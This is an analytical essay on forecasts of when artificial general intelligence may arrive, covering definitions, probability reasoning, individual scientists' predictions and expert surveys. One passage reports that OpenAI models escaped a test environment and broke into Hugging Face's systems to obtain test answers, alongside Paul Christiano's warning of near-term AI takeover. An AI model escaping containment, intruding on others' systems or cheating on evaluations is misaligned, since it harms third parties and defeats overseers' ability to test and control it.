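# Timelines for Artificial General Intelligence and the Predictions That It Could Arrive by 2030

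## What a forecast of AGI is a forecast of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. It is called "general" to distinguish it from narrow systems such as chess programs, which can beat every human at one task but can't do others. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 when discussing automated military production and operations, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it from about 2002. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and several of the largest AI companies now say they are trying to build AGI.

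Forecasters call a prediction of when AGI will arrive a timeline. Timelines range from "it is already here" to the next century. Some of that range comes from real disagreement about the technology, but much of it arises because people use "AGI" to mean different events, or quote different points on what may be the same probability curve.

### How companies make present models

The systems behind the current forecasts are large neural networks, mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a company has the network predict the next item in each sequence from an enormous body of text and other data. After each guess, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a grader or an automatic check scores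 the attempts, and the procedure strengthens behaviour that scored well. Developers then turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser and letting it work in a loop, where it acts, reads the result and acts again.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). As an agent, it fills in online forms, updates customer records, and installs and tests software.

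Much of the evidence about dates rests on a few measurements of this process. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. If methods improve threefold each year, a model that took nine units of compute two years ago takes one unit today, and a developer with nine units can train a better one. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, puts the efficiency gain in training algorithms at three to six times a year over the past decade.

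A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks make progress measurable, but a score also depends on how the testers run the test. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, puts an agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. The same Astra model scored 99.9 per cent when the set-up let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 per cent under the standard test, which discards that reasoning after every move, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains.

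Shane Legg raised a deeper difficulty in an interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*. AGI is by definition about generality, but it is much easier to measure performance at a specific thing. A perfect score on any one benchmark therefore cannot show that AGI has arrived, and a forecaster has to say what evidence would.

### Competing definitions

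OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, a system must be good at a wide range of work and do it without a person directing each step. The charter doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", or whether to measure it by hours, wages or occupations.

The loose definition matters in practice because, on a generous enough reading of OpenAI's charter, AGI has already arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Days earlier Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. That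 score is hard to reconcile with the charter's standard of "most economically valuable work", although no benchmark is a fair sample of the economy.

Legg said later that month that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes the two thresholds he uses. Minimal AGI is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including its greatest achievements, such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so a reader who confuses the two will misread his forecast by that much, apart from any uncertainty about the technology.

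Legg has also proposed a test in which a system would first have to pass all the typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system would then spend months looking for a weakness, and the system would pass only if they found none. This is a much harder standard than a high average score, because one clear weakness is enough to fail.

Demis Hassabis, Legg's fellow co-founder, sets a higher bar. He told an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that AGI must exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can and I mean all" (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). He wants a system that could come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not just solve one, or create a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He then added physical intelligence of the kind that elite athletes have. That addition could move a forecast date by years,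 because the date then depends on robotics as well. His colleagues may not share this requirement. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Hassabis and Legg direct with James Manyika of Google, opened in September 2026 with a definition that mentions only the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI" to "AGI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, has the same computer access as a person working remotely, and can independently carry out tasks that take days or weeks. The system he describes needs no body and runs as millions of copies, each working many times faster than a person.

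Katja Grace and colleagues, who run the largest series of surveys of researchers, ask about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so one would expect similar answers, but in the 2023 survey the median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report these medians and interpret the later date as including economic deployment. But the question was whether machines *could* take over each occupation, so much of the 69-year gap seems to come from the wording.

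HLMI also has a second, considerably weaker meaning. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The stronger definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Term | What the system must be able to do | Whom it must match or beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
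| Minimal AGI (Legg) | The cognitive tasks most people typically do | An ordinary person |
| Full AGI (Legg) | The whole range of human cognition | The greatest scientists and artists |
| AGI (Hassabis) | All human cognitive capabilities, and physical skill | The greatest scientists, artists and athletes |
| AGI (OpenAI) | Most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | "Humans", not further specified |
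| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Work in most relevant fields that a person can do through a computer | A Nobel Prize winner |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, unaided | Human workers, on quality and cost |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | Human workers, on quality and cost |

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried in 2025 to replace the threshold with a scale. They took ten domains of ability from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, adapted the tests psychologists use for each, and rated AI systems against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with long-term memory among the worst deficits. The scale shows where the gaps are, but someone must still decide whether a system that scored 95 per cent would count as AGI if the missing part were something like memory.

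### Three dates for one technology

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, "when AGI arrives" can mean three different moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the existence of a capability, its deployment and the start of its effects on society. A capability exists once some system has it. The first such system will probably be inside the company that developed it, and outsiders may not know about it. Deployment comes when people use the capability widely, in ordinary products and ways of working. The effects on society start when productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states measurably change.

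The gaps between these dates can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must repeat this delay, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and because a capable enough system might help with its own deployment. But the ChatGPT figure measures adoption, and the delay with electricity came after adoption, between factories installing motors and becoming more productive. Fast adoption does not by itself shorten that delay. The argument that AI could help deploy itself is stronger, but it depends on how capable the system is, which is in dispute.

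AI researchers usually forecast the first date and economists the third. A researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major effect on jobs until 2045" can both be right. Several well-known forecasting models predict "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A forecast of transformative AI is therefore by definition a forecast of the last date, even when a newspaper reports it as a forecast of AGI.

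### Reading the probabilities

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over many years rather than a single year. Here are invented numbers for a hypothetical forecaster at the end of 2026, who has chosen one definition of AGI and is predicting when that capability will exist.

| By the end of | Chance that AGI exists |
| --- | --- |
| 2028 | 12% |
| 2030 | 30% |
| 2035 | 50% |
| 2040 | 63% |
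| 2050 | 78% |
| 2100 | 90% |

A forecaster whose median is 2035 gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by that year. She might also give it a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, with 9 per cent each for 2029 and 2030 and less for every other year. She could then truthfully say that 2029 and 2030 are the most likely years for AGI to arrive, and also that it will probably not arrive by 2030. If newspapers reported her median, her 30 per cent figure and these two statements separately, readers could take them for the views of four different people.

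The most likely years come well before the median because the distribution has a long right tail. AGI cannot arrive earlier than now, but it could arrive very late if a method stops working, money runs out, or some missing ability takes forty years to find. In the invented case, 22 per cent of the probability lies beyond 2050, and 10 per cent lies beyond 2100 or on "never". The tail is also why forecasters prefer medians to averages. "Never" has no date to put into an average, and even if one counts only the cases where AGI comes by 2100, a few very late dates raise the average to about 2040, five years after the median.

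Public statements rarely include this much detail. Hassabis said in the spring of 2026 that AGI might come in "2030 plus or minus a year", but he did not say whether 2030 was his median or his most likely year, or how much probability he gave to AGI arriving as late as 2045.

Many forecasts are also conditional: they hold only if something else does, most often that nobody deliberately slows the work down. Let the invented forecaster put the chance of a deliberate slowdown at 25 per cent. She thinks AGI by 2030 has a 38 per cent chance without one and a 6 per cent chance with one. Her overall figure weights each case by how likely it is:

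0.75 × 38% + 0.25 × 6% = 30%

So "38 per cent by 2030, if there is no slowdown" and "30 per cent by 2030" express the same opinion. Her median date, assuming no slowdown, is also earlier than 2035.

Real forecasts carry such conditions, sometimes only in passing. In a 2023 interview, Legg thought AGI achievable in the coming decades provided nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. He also said he would not be surprised if AGI had not arrived by the end of the decade. That is consistent with the 50% chance he gave for 2028, since a miss would not show that the estimate was wrong. Sarma and colleagues assume throughout most of their review that investment and improvement continue, and they list what could break the assumption, including a technical plateau, tight credit, a public backlash and regulation. In September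 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow its releases of the most advanced models, without pausing them, and Legg called the idea "worth considering". A forecast that assumes no slowdown therefore leaves out a possibility that the people building these systems now discuss in public.

### The spread

Different definitions do not explain all the disagreement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of optimism about AI, says he shares Hassabis's definition of AGI, but he expects no AGI this decade. Hassabis said in October 2026 that it could come in 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Stricter definitions do not always go with later dates either. Legg's even chance by 2028 is close to Hassabis's dates, but it is for minimal AGI, a far lower bar than the one Hassabis described at Davos. Sarma and colleagues find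 more broadly that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some scientists at the leading laboratories now say 2028 to 2030, while the most recent large panel of experts has a median near 2050.

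## What leading AI scientists have predicted

Most of the talk about AGI by 2030 comes from a small number of people who build or used to build AI systems. They give their dates in interviews and lectures, usually without a calculation that anyone could check. Several have seen unreleased models, which is a good reason to listen to them, but several also run companies that need investors.

### Hassabis's moving date

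Demis Hassabis has brought forward his predicted date for AGI more than once over the past year. In his latest revision, published on 21 October 2026 in a profile for the Wall Street Journal's magazine, he expects AGI within two to three years. "It's soon," he told the interviewer. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Mint also ran the profile, as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. NDTV and 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reported some of his earlier revisions.

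| When and where | What he said | Years this implies | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025, to Axios | Could be five to ten years away | 2030 to 2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026, Davos | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Marcus |
| April 2026, an interview | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026, to Axios | 2029 or 2030 | 2029 to 2030 | NDTV |
| About the start of June 2026, Stanford | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 | Marcus |
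| October 2026, Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Mint |

Between Davos in January and the October interview, the middle of the predicted window moved from the summer of 2033 to the spring of 2029. That is more than four years earlier, and the two windows don't overlap. The change looks modest in the interview because the interviewer compares the new figure with the "three to five years" given earlier in 2026. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, notes that outlets disagree about the earlier figures, but two of them are the same, since three to five years from the middle of 2026 is 2030 plus or minus a year.

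Gary Marcus set the Davos and Stanford statements side by side in June, as if two different men had made them, and sided with the January one. One innocent explanation would be that Hassabis had changed what he meant by AGI. His Davos definition included athletic skill. In October, according to Mint, he meant the full cognitive range of the human brain, with no mention of the body. The intellectual part of the bar has stayed where it was. Hassabis proposes an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. (Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) has a variant with knowledge up to 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905.)

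The physical requirement may no longer be part of his definition. He said in January that robotics was "still way off", so removing that requirement could account for some of the four years. I doubt it accounts for most of them, because in January he also thought the systems of the day were "nowhere near" the creative part, which is still in his definition.

Marcus treats the revision as a reason to distrust the later date, but it could equally be a reason to think that date is too late. A forecaster who uses all her evidence should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to name an earlier year in three months, she should name it now. Hassabis's large revisions were all in the same direction. Either 2026 brought a series of real surprises, or he was slow to adjust to the evidence, in which case he may not have fully adjusted yet.

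In May, he gave agents as the reason. He told Axios that they were "really happening now" and that one could imagine how much better they would be in another year. He described them as a practice run for AGI. 澎湃新闻 also links the October revision to progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, but success at designing drugs would be odd evidence of general intelligence.

He has been open about what present systems lack. In an April interview with Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, he listed several problems that researchers must solve before AGI, which Tom's Guide summarises:

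- Continual learning: a person picks up a skill on the job and keeps it, whereas a model does not automatically update its underlying knowledge when it meets something new.
- Memory: a model can lose track of important information over a long conversation or task, even though developers have greatly increased the amount of text it can take in at once.
- Reasoning: a model that solves hard mathematical problems can still make an elementary logical mistake.
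- Consistency: the quality of the work varies too much from one attempt to the next for anyone to leave it unsupervised.

That same month he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. Companies can buy more of it on a schedule, whereas the four problems on the list may require new ideas. A date of 2028 or 2029 implies that he expects all four to be solved within three years, either by new methods or by scaling up current ones.

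### Legg's fixed one

Shane Legg has kept almost the same forecast for at least fifteen years. IT之家 reports that he published it on his blog at the end of 2011. Aigazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* describes a 2009 version, with its peak in the mid-2020s and its average near 2028, so the 2011 post probably repeated an earlier forecast. Legg based the forecast on the belief, which he took from a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that computing power and the world's data would grow exponentially for decades. By 2023 he thought that computing power had reached the level AGI needs, and that the next step was to train models on more data than a person could experience in a lifetime.

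Elon Musk said in early 2025 that developers had exhausted the stock of human-made training data during 2024, which, if true, weakens the part of that argument that relies on data. In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA.

Keeping a forecast like this one unchanged for fifteen years takes a lot of good news, even if it looks like stubbornness. Someone who in 2011 gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 might have assigned 30 per cent to the years up to autumn 2026 and 20 per cent to the remainder. If AGI has not arrived by autumn 2026 and she has learned nothing else, her estimate for 2028 would now be 20 out of 70, or 29 per cent. To still say 50 per cent, she must have seen more progress than she expected.

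In late November Legg reportedly raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. Inc. Russia linked the change to that month's scientific results, above all the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found with the company's model Claude. The magazine drew that link itself, and Legg may have had other reasons. An increase from 50 to 65 per cent implies that he considered the new evidence, whatever it was, nearly twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 than if it doesn't.

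Legg and Hassabis disagree by more than the difference between their dates, because Legg's date is for minimal AGI. Legg estimates that full AGI would come three to six years later, which means between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. Hassabis expects a machine of about the standard of full AGI by 2029.

### Amodei, Altman and Musk

Dario Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, so nothing that happens in 2026 can refute his prediction. At Davos in January 2025, according to Kanchwala's second-hand report, he made the stronger prediction that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by early 2028. He bases his reasoning on a hypothesis he formed in 2017 and restated on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026. He thinks ingenuity and new methods matter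 little compared with computing power, data and how long developers train the model (quoted in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA*, 2026). People who accept this hypothesis can estimate an arrival date from a company's spending plans, but that method doesn't work for those who think Hassabis's four gaps need new ideas.

Sam Altman told a summit in India in February 2026 that superintelligence could be two years away. NDTV treats this as a forecast of AGI by 2028, though superintelligence usually means something well beyond human level. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said that it might fail. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and an automated researcher would not need to be good at other kinds of work, such as law or plumbing. Such a system would affect the date of AGI mainly if it could speed up the remaining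 work.

In 2024 Musk said that AGI, defined "as smarter than the smartest human", would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. It had not arrived by the end of 2025. After the Riemann proof, in November 2026, he announced the arrival of superintelligence and the "Singularity", so by his own reckoning his forecast was perhaps a few months off. Few others would judge the forecast that way, because Alpöge guided the work on the proof for months.

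### Hinton, Bengio and Christiano

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and told the New York Times that year that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. On 11 November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that it "might happen within 10 years" (Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026)). On the American programme Firing Line that month he gave a range of three to ten years, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). He is talking about machines that surpass people, which is a more demanding milestone than minimal AGI. In October he also said that governments might have only one or two years left to set up rules and safety tests, which was not a forecast of when AGI would arrive (虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026)).

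Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, estimated in 2023 that human-level AI was five to twenty years away, or between 2028 and 2043. That estimate is old for this subject. Bengio and Hinton both remain deeply worried about the technology. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes LeCun as the only one of the three who isn't.

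Paul Christiano gives the shortest timelines in this group. He helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. Hinton told the Toronto audience that he had been the one scaring other people until he went to Christiano's lectures and heard that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months". Christiano's main warning was of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. A takeover requires very capable systems, but they would not need to match Einstein or compose a symphony, so his three years are not a forecast of AGI in Hassabis's sense. Part of his evidence was an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to their test. The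 incident is a good reason to worry about what capable agents will do, but it is much weaker evidence about when they will be capable of everything.

Other researchers in the same circle have made similar predictions. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said in October that superintelligent AI could be 12 to 18 months away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group, wrote in November that AI progress would explode in 2027 "after all".

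### Why they think it is close

These people share three main reasons, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites all three as evidence, along with the growth of AI companies' revenue.

AI agents became able to carry out tasks with many steps. The Infobae columnist, who builds AI systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps in a row would go off track. His team wrote rules for every case and used the model only to draft text or extract a fact. A system that can't get through ten steps can't do a job, however much it knows, so this change affects many kinds of work at once. It hasn't affected all of them, and 80,000 Hours gives the example that AI still struggles to run a business.

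AI has also started to help build AI. If models speed up the research that produces better models, forecasts based on the past pace will give dates that are too late. The size of this effect is disputed. According to Mother Jones, the research organisation METR estimated in November that development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI assistance, while OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models.

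The third reason is mathematics. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, considers the Riemann proof harder than anything people do in nearly every other field. He infers that models have the raw intelligence for those fields and lack only context and know-how, and that they will therefore soon automate all of AI research (Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*).

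Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but rejects broader conclusions about AI from it. Alpöge had Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have no such checker. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, which did not lead to much outside chess.

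I think Marcus has found the weak step in Wang's argument. How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, and reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check. But the comparison with Deep Blue goes too far, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that do mathematics also write software and operate a web browser. The proof needed a human guide in 2026, but we can't tell from that whether the next one will need a guide in 2029.

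### The scientists who expect longer

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start a company, AMI Labs. He thinks that large language models are a dead end, and his company is working on "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world will behave (Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In a recent interview he supported this with some arithmetic, which appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, pieces of text about as long as a word, and at three bytes each they come to something approaching 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about two megabytes a second reach the brain through the optic nerve:

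16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has already taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest models take in from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but bytes are a rough measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and children born blind still grow up intelligent. His conclusion also applies only to models trained purely on text. Developers already train models on other kinds of data and use reinforcement learning, so LeCun would have to show that these additions fall short as well.

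His better argument is that people learn new things from very little practice, which machines still can't do. When Musk announced superintelligence, LeCun replied on 22 November that, despite billions of hours of training data, there was still no car that could drive itself everywhere, "a task that most 17 year olds can learn in 20 hours of practice". One reader answered that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training first, and another that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Neither reply quite deals with LeCun's point, which is close to the first item on Hassabis's own list. LeCun gave no date, but his view implies a delay until someone finds a new method that works, which he hopes to do himself.

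Marcus predicts that AGI will not arrive this decade. For more than twenty years he has argued that neural networks are not enough and that developers must combine them with symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and ordinary programming. In a November interview he said that companies have been doing this since late 2023 but don't want to admit it, out of pride and because "a simple story" makes it easier to raise money. His claim has some merit, because an agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's commands and controls what information it gets. In March, Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which contained more than 500,000 lines of code.

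Marcus said that neural networks alone would hit a wall and recommended hybrid systems instead. By his account, AI companies now build hybrids, and these work better. If he is right, his forecast of a long wait is weaker, because the industry has adopted his remedy. But he also argues that current AI is still not trustworthy enough for many uses, which is a further reason to expect a long wait.

Two other well-known scientists gave long or doubtful forecasts on Patel's podcast in the autumn of 2025. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that language models are a dead end because they imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of their actions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought AGI was about a decade away, partly because models lack continual learning. Hassabis agrees about that gap but now expects AGI in two to three years, so he and Karpathy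 differ over how long it will take to close. Sutton and Karpathy both spoke before the results of 2026, so their forecasts may not reflect their current views.

### How far to trust them

The usual objection to short timelines is that the people who predict them profit from them. A company that says it is about to build AGI can raise more money than one that says it sells useful software. Anthropic listed its shares in November. Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day in August, but he is still chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and he runs Isomorphic Labs, which raised 2.1 billion dollars in May. The sceptics also have a financial interest, since LeCun's company makes most sense to investors if language models are a dead end.

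But salesmanship does not easily explain everything the short-timeline scientists do. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that people there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and has pledged to donate his equity (Zvi, in *AI #195*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for an industry-wide cap on AI development. Amodei has published a second essay on slowing frontier AI development and set out what he thinks legislation must include (Zvi, in *AI #197*). LeCun, who thinks Amodei is "deluded", calls the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right that it is bad marketing, that is a good reason to think the warnings are sincere.

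A cynic could argue that an industry-wide limit would favor the companies already ahead, and that calling a product dangerously powerful promotes it. That may explain some of what the chief executives say, but not why Coxon gave away his shares, or the views of Hinton, who no longer works for a laboratory. Still, people can be sincere enough to give up a fortune for a belief and be wrong.

A more direct test is to compare company leaders' predictions with what happened, as *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) does for the past 18 months. AI experts and the general public underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Interpreting their "six months" as "six to eighteen months" would have produced good forecasts.

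Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he is not a neutral judge of these predictions. His result also covers short-range claims about particular abilities, and nobody knows whether the same correction applies to AGI. If it did, Hassabis's estimate of two to three years would become two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. AGI by 2030 would still be possible, but less likely than Hassabis's original statement suggests.

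Scientists can have a motive other than money for naming early dates. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. The aim is respectable, but a date chosen for its effect is less useful as an estimate. Hinton and Christiano also want governments to act.

Insiders at AI companies have better information than outsiders because they use models months before the public does and see how fast the next ones are improving. Outsiders often have to take this on trust. Anthropic, for example, removed the most important evidence from METR's published report on the ground that it would help competitors. But insiders mostly see software and AI research, where machines can test much of the work. A programmer whose job has changed radically in a year may overestimate how soon the same will happen to a nurse or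 a judge. One insider, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, has argued in a paper that language models lack the creative leap of human genius, which Hassabis's definition requires.

These forecasts are also not independent of one another. Listening to Christiano made Hinton more frightened. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said in November that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones describes the field of AI safety as a small world. People who think AGI is near are more likely to take a job at a company trying to build it, so insiders' short timelines partly reflect who chooses to work there, not only what they learn there. Journalists are also more likely to report a scientist who says "two years" than one who says "some time around 2050, but I really don't know."

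## Surveys of researchers and expert panels

In a survey, hundreds or thousands of people answer the same question, and most of them have never been asked by a journalist to predict a date. Respondents have predicted much later dates for AGI than the heads of AI laboratories have, although the two groups are rarely predicting quite the same thing.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most recent large expert forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that answers new questions about AI every month. The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, published the results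 in a post, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

For this question, AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, meaning one who is better than nine in ten colleagues. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, compared with how well people did them in 2025.
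- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes the definition hard to meet. A system that outperformed nine in ten lawyers, programmers and accountants would not meet it if it were only mediocre at diplomacy. The definition doesn't require a robot body or a new theory of physics, but it excludes any model that a company has not released, however capable.

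The panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. Using the panel's agreement makes the question practical to resolve, since it doesn't require testing a system in every occupation. But the predicted year may be later than the arrival of AGI itself, because a system could exist for some time before most of the panel accepted that it qualified.

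The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying puts it back:

0.80 × 25% = 20% by 2039

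0.80 × 50% = 40% by 2050

0.80 × 75% = 60% by 2065

On these figures, the chance that AGI will have arrived does not reach 50 per cent until about 2057. The post gives no figure for 2030. If the 20 per cent chance were spread evenly over the years to the end of 2039, about 7 per cent would fall by the end of 2030.

The products are approximate because each figure is a median across experts, and the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. A hypothetical example with three experts shows how large the error can be.

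| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2039, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2039 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Expert B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Expert C | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 20 per cent, but the median of the three experts' own overall figures is 12.5 per cent. With other answers, multiplying the medians could give a figure that is too low instead of too high.

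Answers to another question in the same wave suggest that experts don't think AI needs to pass this test to change the world. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 24 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as agriculture, and 11 per cent that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. The combined 35 per cent is well above the roughly 20 per cent for AGI by 2039. Some of the difference may be because a few very high answers raise an average more than a median. The rest implies that many panelists think AI could become as important as farming while still falling short in some office job.

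### The panel's near-term forecasts

The panel also made predictions for the end of 2026, which can be checked sooner than its forecasts for 2050. One was about the 80 per cent time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

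On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected over eight months.

The panel had been too cautious before, which is a stronger reason to doubt it than one result from one model, since the record moves in jumps. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 per cent in 2026. Benchmark progress outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

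These misses are a reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, but we can't infer from them by how much, because they concern programming, where progress has been fastest, and the date depends on the office occupation where progress is slowest. The median expert expects models to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. So the typical expert already expects AI to handle a day's programming soon, and the rest of professional work to take a couple of decades more.

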